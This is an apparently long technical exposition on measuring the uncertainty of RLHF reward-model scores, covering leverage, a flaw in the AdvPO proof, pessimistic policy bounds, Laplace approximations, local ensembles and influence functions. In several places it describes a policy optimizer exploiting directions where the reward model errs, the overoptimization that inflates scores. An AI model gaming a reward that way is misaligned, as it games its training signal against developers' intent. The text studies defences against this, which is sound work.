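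### A gap in the AdvPO proof

Zhang and colleagues use the separate sum in AdvPO, their method for making policy optimization cautious about uncertain rewards. Their matrix M is λI plus φφᵀ for both responses in every pair. They state that, with high probability, the true head weights w* satisfy

(ŵ − w*)ᵀM(ŵ − w*) ≤ b²

for some constant b. Their full theorem also assumes an infinitely wide network, but this step concerns only the head. It would guarantee that the midpoints help to determine the weights, which seems impossible given the identity above.

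The proof starts from a vector G that compares the fitted choice probabilities with the true ones. For each pair, it multiplies the error in the probability of the chosen response by that response's embedding, then does the same for the rejected response. The two probabilities add up to 1, so their errors are equal and opposite, and the sum simplifies to

G = Σ (p̂ − p*)z,

where p̂ and p* are the fitted and true probabilities. Only differences remain. Next, the proof borrows an inequality to conclude that (ŵ − w*)ᵀM(ŵ − w*) is at most GᵀM⁻¹G/κ², where κ is a lower limit on the slope of the logistic function.

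The inequality comes from *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017). In that paper's setting, each label belongs to a single feature vector X, and its probability depends only on Xᵀθ, where θ is the weight vector. An error in θ then changes G by at least κ times ΣXXᵀ applied to that error, which is why ΣXXᵀ appears in the result. In a comparison, the probability depends on zᵀw, so z replaces X and the same argument gives the differenced sum, Σzzᵀ.

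The pair (5,1) and (5,−1) is a counterexample to the version with separate sums. If the true first weight is t and the fitted one is 0, the left side includes 50t². The right side doesn't depend on t, because the first weight affects neither probability. The inequality is therefore false for large enough t, and this step fails as written.

Replacing M with the differenced sum corrects the algebra, but the result of Li and colleagues also requires enough data in every direction. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix must exceed a constant times d² + log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. That eigenvalue is zero if no pair differs in some direction. Even if the data cover all directions equally, the condition requires about 140 trillion comparisons for d = 4,096 features scaled to length 1, using their constants for the logistic function and a noise parameter of ½.

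The gap affects the guarantee more than the method, because AdvPO doesn't calculate b from the theorem. Zhang and colleagues tried four values of b² between 1 and 15 and chose one by its results on validation prompts. The separate sum also measures whether a response's embedding resembles those the head was trained on, and a response far from all of them deserves suspicion. But low leverage under the separate sum does not show that the comparisons support the score. AdvPO subtracts reference responses, which removes the prompt constant but does not solve the problem in the bilingual example, where the sample and its reference differ along the direction that M wrongly treats as covered.

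### From leverage to an error bound

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that does use differences. It rests on several assumptions:

- The true reward is exactly linear in the features, r*(x,y) = w*ᵀφ(x,y), with no remainder.
- The features are known and fixed, and no embedding is longer than L.
- The true weights have length at most B, add up to zero, and the fit searches only among such weights.
- Annotators choose independently according to the Bradley–Terry model, with this one reward.

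Linearity is the most important of these assumptions. Without it, there may be no w* for the fitted weights to approach, and leverage measures only the uncertainty about the best linear fit. The second assumption is also false for most reward models, because training normally changes the embedding too, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. On the last assumption, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends treating the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a more complex feedback process.

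Let A now be the unweighted differenced sum Σzzᵀ + λI. (The paper divides everything by the number of comparisons, n.) With probability at least 1 − δ,

(ŵ − w*)ᵀA(ŵ − w*) ≤ c², where c = C√((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²).

C is a constant that the paper doesn't specify, and γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take under the assumptions. The proof can leave the weights out of A because it uses this smallest weight for every comparison. Two scores can differ by at most 2LB, so γ = 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)). The proof uses this value, although the statement of the lemma has LB rather than 2LB in the exponents.

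The inequality describes an ellipsoid around ŵ that very likely contains w*. Along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue a, the ellipsoid extends c/√a on either side of ŵ, so it is long in directions where the training pairs hardly differ. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) calls the corresponding measure of length, without the penalty, the data-induced semi-norm. It is only a semi-norm because a nonzero error in the weights can have length zero.

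One application of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the ellipsoid into a bound for a particular response. For a policy sample whose embedding differs from the reference by u, the error in the score difference is (ŵ − w*)ᵀu. Writing this as the product of A^½(ŵ − w*) and A^−½u gives

|(ŵ − w*)ᵀu| ≤ c · √(uᵀA⁻¹u) = c√h.

So the largest possible error grows with the square root of leverage. For some weights on the surface of the ellipsoid, the error equals the bound, so no tighter bound follows from the ellipsoid alone.

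The constant c is too large to use directly. For example, a model might have 4,096 features, no penalty, and 100,000 training comparisons that cover every direction, with score differences of up to 4.6 points. Then 1/γ is 101, √(d + log(1/δ)) is about 64 for δ = 0.05, and c is about 6,500 times C. The average training pair has an unweighted leverage of d/n, or 0.04, so the bound is about 1,300 points times C. The large-sample approximation gives a standard error of about 0.4 points for an even pair at the average leverage.

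Part of this gap comes from worst-case assumptions, but the factor of roughly √d is there so that the bound holds in all directions at once. A standard error only covers a direction chosen in advance, and a policy is optimized after the weights have been fitted, so optimization can find the direction in which the error most inflates the reward. In practice, the dependence on √h carries over, but developers have to tune the multiplier.

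### The pessimistic policy

Zhu and colleagues use the ellipsoid to choose a policy. They value each policy under the least favourable weights in the ellipsoid, then pick the policy with the highest such value. Let ū be the policy's average embedding over the prompts, minus a fixed reference vector v. The worst case has a simple formula:

pessimistic value = ŵᵀū − c√(ūᵀA⁻¹ū).

The penalty depends on the leverage of the responses' average features, rather than on the average of their individual leverages. Two responses that depart from the data in opposite directions can therefore cancel in the penalty, because no single set of weights is unfavourable to both.

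For any given weights, subtracting v lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. It does change the penalty, for the same reason that a reference response changed the leverage from 101 to 0.99 earlier. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. The average embedding of one reference response per prompt is also valid, and subtracting it removes the component shared by responses to the same prompt.

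The guarantee follows in three steps if w* lies in the ellipsoid and all values are measured relative to v. First, the chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value. Second, its pessimistic value is at least that of the best policy, because the method picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Third, the best policy's pessimistic value is at most 2c√h* below its true value, where h* is the leverage of that policy's average embedding, measured from v. The chosen policy therefore falls short of the best one by at most 2c√h*.

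This h* is the coverage term. The comparisons need to cover the best policy, but they don't need to cover bad policies that an optimizer might otherwise choose, since the penalty lowers their scores. The same bound holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the pessimistic policy is nearly as good as every policy that the data cover well. If the best responses are unlike anything annotators compared, h* is large and the guarantee is weak. Pessimism may then reject real improvements along with false ones.

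Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that maximizes the fitted reward without the penalty has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, whatever the number of comparisons n. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method can improve on the pessimistic policy's worst-case guarantee across all problems with the same limit on the coverage term. They link the four-response problem to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. The example shows that fitting the reward well on average may not be enough even when the true reward is linear, but it doesn't establish how much of the overoptimization in language models has this cause.

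## Can leverage be computed for a neural reward model?

The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues apply to a linear head on fixed features, but the head is a tiny part of a neural reward model, and training normally changes the features too. Computing leverage for the head alone still takes little compute, and versions that cover more of the network exist but take more. Whether leverage can be interpreted as it is in linear regression depends on how well the embedding separates different responses, and on a regularization constant that the comparisons hardly constrain.

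### The last-layer recipe

Suppose a trained reward model has a head with d = 4,096 weights. Computing leverage takes four steps:

1. Run every training comparison through the reward model once more and save the embeddings of both responses.
2. Subtract one embedding from the other to get z, add up p(1 − p)zzᵀ over all comparisons, and add λI. The result is A.
3. Invert A once.
4. For each policy sample, subtract the embedding of a reference response to get u, and compute h = uᵀA⁻¹u.

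The first step takes almost all the computation. In a model with 7 billion parameters, one forward pass over a 300-token response takes about 4 × 10¹² arithmetic operations. Building A from 100,000 stored comparisons takes about 3 × 10¹² in total, less than scoring a single response. During policy optimization, the reward model already computes the embedding to produce the score, so the only extra work is a matrix–vector product, which Zhang and colleagues put at O(d²). That is about 34 million operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the forward pass. If developers retrain the reward model, its embeddings change and they have to repeat all four steps.

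### The same number in Bayesian statistics

Leverage equals the variance of a regression prediction divided by the noise variance only when the regression has no penalty. If the data contribute an eigenvalue a to the Gram matrix along some direction, the penalized estimate along that direction has variance a/(a + λ)² over repeated draws of the labels, in units of the noise variance. With no data (a = 0) this variance is zero, because the penalty sets the weight to zero every time. But the leverage h of a unit vector in that direction is 1/(a + λ), which is largest when a = 0.

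Leverage h measures uncertainty in the Bayesian sense. Suppose that before seeing any data we give each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/λ, where σ² is the noise variance. After the data, Bayesian linear regression gives the weights a Gaussian distribution centred on the penalized estimate, with covariance σ²(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹. The posterior variance of the prediction at x is then σ²h.

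A Gaussian process gives the same answer by another route. It is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a kernel that gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs. With the linear kernel φᵀφ′/λ and a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance at φ is

k(φ,φ) − kᵀ(K + I)⁻¹k,

where K holds the kernel values among the training points and the vector k holds those between φ and the training points. A standard matrix identity turns this into φᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹φ. The Gaussian process version inverts an n × n matrix instead of a d × d one, so it saves work only when there are fewer training points than features. Zhang and colleagues, who tried Gaussian processes as an alternative, used 2,000 randomly chosen training points. Other kernels give other answers. With the popular radial kernel, the variance levels off far from the data, whereas leverage keeps growing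 with the square of the distance.

Comparisons have a logistic loss, so the posterior isn't exactly Gaussian. The Laplace approximation replaces the log posterior with its second-order Taylor expansion around the fitted weights, which gives a Gaussian with covariance A⁻¹, where A is the information matrix from the recipe. This covariance needs no separate noise scale because the Bradley–Terry model already fixes how noisy the choices are. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) applied this approximation to a head of about 512 weights on a reward model built from Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They left out the other layers because the full Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is too large to store and can have negative eigenvalues, which would imply negative variances.

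The Gaussian is symmetric, but the true posterior may not be. The feature that annotators preferred 99 times out of 100 has a fitted weight of 4.6 with a standard error of 1, so the approximation treats weights of 2.6 and 6.6 as equally plausible. But the log-likelihood drops by 4.2 at 2.6 and by only 1.1 at 6.6, so the data are stronger evidence against a much lower weight than against a much higher one. For a policy sample with a lot of this feature, the approximation therefore overstates the risk that the score is too high, which errs on the side of caution.

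Some methods keep the leverage formula but use a different matrix. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the covariance of features from SFT responses. The resulting score measures how unusual a response is for the SFT model, so a direction in which SFT responses vary widely counts as safe even if no annotator compared two responses that differ along it.

### Leverage for the whole network

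To include the other layers, we can approximate the score near the trained parameters θ̂ by a straight line:

r(x,y;θ) ≈ r(x,y;θ̂) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂),

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to every parameter. This is a linear model with g in place of φ, so the same algebra applies. With g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses,

A = Σ p(1 − p)(g⁺ − g⁻)(g⁺ − g⁻)ᵀ + λI.

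The sum is the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which for this loss is also the Fisher information matrix. It leaves out the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the score, so it never has negative eigenvalues. The gradient with respect to the head's weights is φ, so last-layer leverage is the leverage with all other parameters held fixed. With the same λ, it never exceeds the leverage for the whole network.

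For 7 billion parameters, A would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. 100,000 comparisons can inform at most 100,000 directions, so λ alone determines A in nearly all of the 7 billion. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) makes the problem manageable with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix, the product of two thin matrices. The paper applies the Laplace approximation to these corrections in a reward model with 70 million parameters, and lowers each score by a multiple of the resulting variance or standard deviation.

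Yang and colleagues use the variance of a response's own score, without a reference response, so it includes uncertainty about the level shared by all responses to the prompt. Suppose the shared part contributes a variance of 100 and two responses add 1 and 4 of their own, with no correlation between the parts. The standard deviations are then 10.05 and 10.20, so a penalty based on them barely separates the responses. Without the shared part, they would be 1 and 2. A variance penalty keeps the full difference of 3, which may help explain why Yang and colleagues saw a slight advantage for it, though they found the two penalties about equally good overall.

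Gradients also take more compute than embeddings. Computing a gradient adds roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so finding g for every policy sample about triples the compute needed for scoring. Running an ensemble of three reward models takes about the same amount.

### Local ensembles and the choice of cut-off

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) had earlier proposed a related measure for neural networks in general. To find poorly determined predictions, the method checks whether parameter changes that leave the training loss almost unchanged would alter the prediction.

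The eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of the Hessian, in decreasing order of eigenvalue size, run from directions that the data determine well to directions in which the loss is nearly flat. The extrapolation score ignores the first m and measures how much of the test gradient g lies in the rest:

E = √(Σ (vᵢᵀg)²), summed over i > m.

If we nudge the parameters at random within the flat directions, with the same small variance ε in each, the standard deviation of the change in the prediction is √ε · E, to first order. The nudged models form the "local ensemble", but we can compute E without building them. In practice, we compute the top m eigenvectors of the Hessian with the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only Hessian-vector products, and subtract from g its projection onto them.

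In the same terms, leverage is h = Σ (vᵢᵀg)²/(aᵢ + λ), where aᵢ are the eigenvalues. Multiplying h by λ gives each direction a weight of λ/(aᵢ + λ), which is near 1 when aᵢ is far below λ and near 0 when it is far above. Local ensembles use a sharp cut-off at m instead of this gradual weighting, so each weight is exactly 1 or 0.

Madras and colleagues first compared the score with real ensembles. They trained twenty networks on each of four small datasets, changing only the random seed. Across test points, the correlation between the average score and the spread of the twenty predictions was 0.87 on wine quality, 0.76 on both Boston house prices and abalone age, and 0.50 on diabetes progression.

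The next test resembles the two-feature example, where the point (1, −1) had ordinary values in an unusual combination. They added features that each blended two existing ones, then broke that relationship in some test points by drawing the new feature separately. The extrapolation score detected these points better than the distance to the nearest normal example did, whether they measured distance between inputs, between hidden activations or between last-layer features.

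The score was less reliable on photographs. Madras and colleagues trained four classifiers on celebrity faces selected so that the label always matched an irrelevant attribute. In one case, every man in the training set wore eyeglasses and no woman did. On test faces that broke the pattern, the classifiers were wrong 90–98% of the time. A detector's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The score's AUCs in the four cases were 0.36, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.58. A variant based on the gradient of the loss had AUCs of 0.77 and 0.68 in the two cases where the label was sex, but about 0.45 in the two where it was attractiveness. One possible explanation is that a network relying on eyeglasses is too far in parameter space from one relying on the face for small parameter changes to turn one into the other. Madras and colleagues acknowledge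 that full ensembles can capture such separate solutions and that their method cannot. The same limit would apply to reward models from different pretraining runs, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to disagree most.

Choosing m is still difficult. The score overstates extrapolation if m is so small that it includes well-determined directions, but it misses directions that the data leave open if m is too large. For the faces, Madras and colleagues used 3,000 eigenvectors in a network with 1.37 million parameters, and adding eigenvectors improved detection in only two of the four cases. Memory was a constraint, since each eigenvector has one entry per parameter. In a 7-billion-parameter reward model, 3,000 eigenvectors would contain 21 trillion numbers. In *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) used the smallest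 m at which the score began to settle for all their test points, which was 12. Their network had only about a thousand parameters, so they could compute the whole Hessian. Their rule also depends on the test points, so m might have to change if the policy learns a new kind of response.

The more recent *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix and saves memory by compressing each eigenvector with a random projection as soon as it is computed. The paper tests image classifiers with up to 200 million parameters, giving every method enough memory for three uncompressed eigenvectors. The compressed version beat ordinary local ensembles on seven of eight image classes held out of training, with AUCs from 0.37 to 0.83. But in the smallest network, trained on handwritten digits, its AUC for pictures of clothing was 0.26,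 meaning it usually scored clothing as more familiar than digits. An ensemble of separately trained networks reached 0.94.

Even the compressed method must store at least one number per parameter to score a new input, as much as a second copy of the model, so it loses the main advantage over ensembles. According to *RewardUQ*, work on reward models usually limits the Laplace approximation to a subset of parameters, such as the head or a LoRA correction. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) takes a different Bayesian approach, in which the reward model infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations in its input.

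### An infinite-width theorem with an unknown constant

AdvPO uses last-layer leverage, and Zhang and colleagues support it with a theorem about neural networks. It says that, with high probability,

|r*(x,y) − r̂(x,y)| ≤ b√(φᵀM⁻¹φ) + const,

where r* is the true reward, r̂ the fitted one, and M the sum of outer products of the individual embeddings plus λI. Besides the step that wrongly treats the two responses in a pair as separate observations, the theorem relies on two assumptions about the network. It must be infinitely wide, and its neural tangent kernel matrix must be positive definite. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients g for two inputs. In a suitable infinite-width limit, training moves the parameters so little that these gradients stay as they were at the start, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Positive definiteness means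 that the gradients of different training responses are linearly independent.

The proof shows where the constant comes from. It writes the true reward as

r*(x,y) = φ(x,y)ᵀw* + w₀ᵀJ₀(x,y)(ω* − ω₀).

Here w₀ is the head's initial weight vector, J₀ is the derivative of the initial embedding with respect to the parameters ω that produce it, and ω* − ω₀ is the difference between the ideal and initial values of those parameters. The second term is the part of the reward that the trained embedding does not express linearly. The proof bounds the size of this term and treats the bound as a constant.

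Zhang and colleagues argue that the constant makes no difference when comparing the uncertainty of two responses, but this is true only of the upper bounds. The actual error from the embedding depends on x and y. It could be 0.1 points for one response and 3 for another with the same leverage, and the theorem would still hold with a constant of 3. This error could well be larger for unfamiliar responses, which are the ones a detector needs to find. Since the theorem gives no value for the constant, it doesn't limit the error of any actual reward model.

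The proof also assumes that the initial weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumptions by citing earlier work that used similar ones to describe language model fine-tuning, but the case for AdvPO's uncertainty measure still has to come from experiments.

### When different responses share an embedding

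The loss that trains the embedding depends only on score differences, so minimizing it does not require the network to preserve a distinction that never affected a comparison. If no response in the training pairs contained an invented citation, the network might map an answer with real citations and one with invented citations to almost the same vector. The two answers would then get almost the same score and leverage for any choice of A or λ. Leverage computed for the whole network might still differ between them, because two responses with the same final embedding can have different activations in earlier layers, and hence different gradients.

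Researchers call this feature collapse. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied it in networks that feed their features to a Gaussian process. The training objective penalizes the log determinant of the kernel matrix, and the network can reduce this penalty by mapping inputs close together. One such model classified everyday objects with 93.6% accuracy, but its uncertainty separated them from pictures of house numbers with an AUC of only 0.498. A version whose features had to roughly preserve distances between inputs reached 0.959. A second method improved from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained versions used different network architectures, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

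Reward models don't have the log-determinant penalty, and they start with a rich embedding from pretraining on text. How much of that embedding preference training keeps has to be measured. Preserving distances would also be harder to define for text, because adding the single word "not" can make a correct answer false.

Another weakness of a linear model with a fixed number of features is that it can become certain about regions where it has no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example. Their model was very uncertain in a region without data after training on 1,000 points, but as certain there as anywhere else after training on a million points from the same distribution. The extra points had determined all the weights, and the weights determine the prediction everywhere.

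Large preference datasets could have the same effect. The Skywork reward models tested in *RewardUQ* were trained on about 26 million comparisons. If those covered all 4,096 directions of an embedding, the average unweighted leverage of a training pair would be about 0.00016. Even for a pair with 100 times that leverage, the standard error of the score difference would be only about 0.25 points, assuming the training pairs were evenly matched. A reward model trained on that much data can still be badly wrong, but the error would mostly come from its features, and leverage would not reflect it.

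In *RewardUQ*, methods that kept the embedding frozen, including the Bayesian linear head, did considerably better when it came from a model already tuned on preferences than when it came from a general language model. With a general model's embedding, they did worse than methods that fine-tuned the network itself. The formula for h requires features that are fixed with respect to the data used to fit the head. Developers can meet this requirement by training the embedding on one set of comparisons, freezing it, and fitting the head to a fresh set. This doesn't restore any distinctions that the embedding has lost.

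### The regularizer decides thin directions

Suppose the comparisons contribute an eigenvalue of 0.01 in some direction. A unit vector along it has leverage 1/(0.01 + λ), which is about 0.99 at λ = 1 and about 91 at λ = 0.001. In a well-covered direction with eigenvalue 1,000, the leverage is about 0.001 in both cases. The choice of λ therefore matters most when the comparisons do little to determine a response's score.

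The choice of λ can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one policy sample differs from its reference by one unit along the thin direction, and another differs by 20 units along a direction with eigenvalue 100. The second sample's leverage is about 4 at both λ = 1 and λ = 0.001. The first sample's leverage is lower than that at λ = 1 and much higher at λ = 0.001, so which sample is ranked as more uncertain depends on λ.

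In Bayesian terms, 1/λ is the variance we assign to each weight before seeing any comparisons. The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the embeddings. If we multiply all embeddings by 10 and divide the weights by 10, every score stays the same, but λ = 1 now gives the leverage that λ = 0.01 gave before. A value of λ that works for one reward model may therefore be wrong for another.

The usual remedy is to tune λ on held-out comparisons, as *RewardUQ* did. But held-out pairs from the same source also hardly differ along thin directions, so they provide little evidence about the right value there, and the tuning mostly reflects directions in which λ matters less. Choosing λ for numerical convenience is no better. Dawid and colleagues needed to make a Hessian with negative eigenvalues invertible, so they added slightly more than the size of the most negative one, leaving a smallest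 eigenvalue of 0.01. For another method in the same toolbox, they added a further 1. A unit gradient along the corresponding eigenvector would have leverage 100 with the first setting and 0.99 with the second.

For the last layer, the effect of λ is easy to check because a single eigendecomposition of the Gram matrix gives every sample's leverage at any λ, using h = Σ (vᵢᵀu)²/(aᵢ + λ). Samples that rank high over a wide range of λ are safer to flag than those that rank high at only one value.

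The effective dimension summarizes what λ does to the model as a whole:

d_eff = Σ aᵢ/(aᵢ + λ).

A direction adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension if the data determine it much more strongly than the regularizer does, and nearly 0 in the opposite case. Suppose that of 4,096 eigenvalues, 100 equal 1,000, another 1,000 equal 1, and the remaining 2,996 equal 0.001. The effective dimension is then about 603 at λ = 1 and about 2,597 at λ = 0.001. The effective dimension equals the sum of the training leverages, so the rule of thumb that flags training pairs above twice the average leverage has a cut-off of 2d_eff/n. With 100,000 comparisons, that cut-off is 0.012 at λ = 1 and 0.052 at λ = 0.001.

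Real spectra rarely fall into such neat groups. Miani and colleagues cite several studies in which the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix decay roughly exponentially. If each eigenvalue is 1% smaller than the one before, dividing λ by 1,000 adds about 690 effective dimensions, as long as eigenvalues remain on both sides of λ. Such a spectrum has no gap to suggest where to set λ or the cut-off m. A small effective dimension also doesn't show that the comparisons cover the embedding well, because raising λ lowers the effective dimension and every leverage without adding any data.

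## What do influence functions reveal about the score of a response?

Leverage measures how weakly the training comparisons determine a score, but it doesn't identify which comparisons the score depends on. Two policy samples can have the same leverage even if one score depends on a hundred annotators' choices and the other on a single choice. Influence functions can distinguish these cases because they estimate how a score would change if one comparison were given slightly more weight in training. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

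### The influence of one comparison

Let θ̂ be the trained reward model's parameters, which minimize the total loss L(θ). This is the sum of the losses ℓⱼ(θ) on all the comparisons, plus any penalty. Now give comparison i a small extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the new minimizer. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so we can differentiate it with respect to ε. At ε = 0 the result is Hθ′(0) + ∇ℓᵢ = 0, where H is the Hessian of L at θ̂. The parameters therefore move at the rate −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, and by the chain rule the score of a policy sample changes at the rate

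Iᵢ = −∇r(x,y)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) applies the same derivation to any differentiable measurement of a model's behaviour. Removing the comparison corresponds to ε = −1, so the score should change by about −Iᵢ.

For a linear head on fixed embeddings, H is the information matrix A, and ∇ℓᵢ is −(1 − pᵢ)zᵢ, where pᵢ is the fitted probability of the annotator's choice. If u is again the difference between the embeddings of the policy sample and a reference response, the influence on the score difference is

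Iᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) · uᵀA⁻¹zᵢ.

Choices the model already predicts with near certainty have little influence, because the factor 1 − pᵢ is close to zero for them. The other factor is large when the pair differs in the same direction as the policy sample and its reference, especially if few other comparisons cover that direction. Computing leverage already requires A⁻¹u, so the extra work is one dot product per comparison. For 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, that is about 800 million operations, far fewer than a forward pass through the reward model takes.

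When the reward model is fitted without a penalty, the influences of the comparisons on a response's score add up to zero, because the gradients of the comparisons cancel at the minimum. Some comparisons raise the score and others lower it by the same total amount, so the influences are not shares of the score.

### Checking the estimate against exact deletion

Linear regression allows an exact check. With a loss of e²/2 for each observation, the gradient is −eᵢxᵢ and the Hessian is XᵀX. The estimated effect of deleting observation i on the prediction at x is therefore

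−xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · eᵢ,

while the exact effect is this quantity divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the observation's leverage. At a leverage of 0.01 the estimate is only 1% too small. For beam 4 in Hoaglin and Welsch's data, with its leverage of 0.604, the true effect is 2.5 times the estimate.

The same error affects groups. A first-order estimate for a group is the sum of its members' influences, which ignores that removing one observation changes the fit less when similar ones remain. In the masking example, each of the twenty outliers has an influence of 0.032 on the prediction at (1, −1), for a sum of 0.64, but removing all twenty lowers the prediction by 3.2.

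Applying the influence formula to an observation's own loss gives the numerator of Cook's distance. This quantity is usually called self-influence, as in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions*. In linear regression its size is e²h, and dividing that by ps²(1 − h)² gives Cook's distance. For a preference comparison, self-influence is h(1 − p)/p, which is again the numerator of Cook's distance.

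Cook's distance and self-influence rank observations similarly when all leverages are small, but their rankings can differ greatly when some are high. Cook's four hypothetical observations have equal Cook's distances, yet the one with leverage 0.25 has 56 times the self-influence of the one with leverage 0.9. An audit that ranks training comparisons by self-influence can therefore overlook a comparison that the model fits closely only because nothing else constrains the model there.

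### From influences to a variance

The jackknife estimates the variance of a prediction by leaving out each observation in turn and adding up the squared changes. The infinitesimal jackknife uses influences in place of these changes, so it needs no refitting. In linear regression the sum is

Σ Iᵢ² = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ eᵢ²xᵢxᵢᵀ) (XᵀX)⁻¹x.

If the linear model is correct and has constant noise variance σ², and individual leverages are small, then eᵢ² averages about σ². The middle matrix is then close to σ²XᵀX, and the expression reduces to approximately σ²h.

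The sum of squared influences can differ from σ²h when the noise isn't uniform. Suppose the noise has twice the standard deviation in the outcomes that separate two correlated features. If σ² is estimated mostly from other outcomes, σ²h can be up to four times too small in that direction, whereas the squared influences use the residuals from the noisier outcomes themselves. Summing the squares still assumes that observations are independent. If twenty comparisons each have an influence of 1, their squares add up to 20. But if all twenty come from one annotator with a consistent quirk, it is safer to add the influences before squaring, which gives 400.

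For a reward model's head, (1 − pᵢ)² takes the place of eᵢ². When the fitted probabilities are correct, its expected value is p(1 − p), and the sum of squared influences is approximately

h − λ‖A⁻¹u‖².

As with the penalized regression estimate, this jackknife variance is zero if no training pair differs along u. Every influence is also zero, because reweighting the comparisons cannot change a weight that none of them affects. A response's score can therefore look perfectly stable by both measures when the reward model is extrapolating completely, so influence can supplement leverage for detecting extrapolation but cannot replace it.

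### What the comparisons add to leverage

In the earlier example with 200 comparisons, annotators split evenly on the first feature and preferred more of the second 99 times out of 100. A policy sample that exceeds its reference by 50 units on the first feature has a leverage of 100, and one that exceeds its reference by 10 units on the second has a leverage of 101, so the two look about equally uncertain on leverage alone.

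For the first sample, 100 comparisons have influences of 1 or −1, so each contributes 1% of the jackknife variance. For the second, the one dissenting choice has an influence of −10 and the other 99 choices have about 0.1 each. The dissenting choice accounts for 99% of the variance, so a developer who doubts the second score should reread it first. Removing it would raise the policy sample's score even higher.

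A single comparison can also create a high score. Suppose only one training pair differs on some feature, by one unit, and the annotator chose the response with more of it. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the fitted weight is about 1.63. A policy sample with ten more units than its reference gains 16.3 points from this one choice. The sample's leverage is about 423, which marks the score as doubtful. The influence values also show which comparison is responsible, since all the others have an influence of zero.

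The size of the estimate is less accurate. It implies that deleting the comparison would lower the sample's score by 6.9 points, but the deletion would remove all 16.3. The comparison has a leverage of 0.58 in its own fit, and dividing 6.9 by 1 − 0.58 recovers the correct figure.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

These quantities are easy to compute for the head alone, but influence through the whole network requires H⁻¹ for millions or billions of parameters, and every approximation of it loses some information.

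Iterative solvers find the product of H⁻¹ and the gradient of the score without computing H⁻¹ itself. They solve (H + λI)v = ∇r for v, where λ is a damping constant. The conjugate gradient method does this by repeatedly multiplying trial vectors by H, without storing the matrix. A related method, LiSSA, builds up the answer from random batches of training data. Both approach the exact answer with enough steps, but Hong and colleagues note that this can take thousands. Stopping early leaves an error, and *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that truncating LiSSA has the same effect as extra damping. Each policy sample also requires solving the system again.

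**Kronecker factors.** K-FAC replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix and ignores interactions between layers. It approximates each layer's matrix by the Kronecker product of two small ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 3 × 10¹⁴ to 34 million. The product is exact only if inputs and gradients are independent, so K-FAC loses patterns such as an input feature that appears mainly alongside large errors. EK-FAC refines the approximation by correcting the eigenvalues but keeps the same eigenvectors. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scaled influence estimates to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with a previous maximum of 300 million.

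Hong and colleagues tested small networks that classify digits and found that more accurate Hessian approximations consistently gave better influence scores. K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused most of the loss in score quality.

The Hessian is an average over training examples, and *DataInf* (2023) replaces the inverse of this average with the average of the individual inverses. Each individual inverse has a simple formula, so the calculation needs only dot products between gradients. The bound on the approximation error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so the method suits LoRA fine-tuning, which trains few parameters per layer.

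The swap also shrinks the difference between well-covered and thinly covered directions. Suppose half of the training gradients are unit vectors along one direction, 1% are unit vectors along a second, perpendicular direction, and the damping is 0.01. The true inverse is about 2 along the first direction and 50 along the second, a 25-fold difference. DataInf gives about 50 and 99, only a twofold difference. Leverage measures this contrast, so DataInf is a poor choice for finding extrapolation, even if it ranks training examples well for other purposes.

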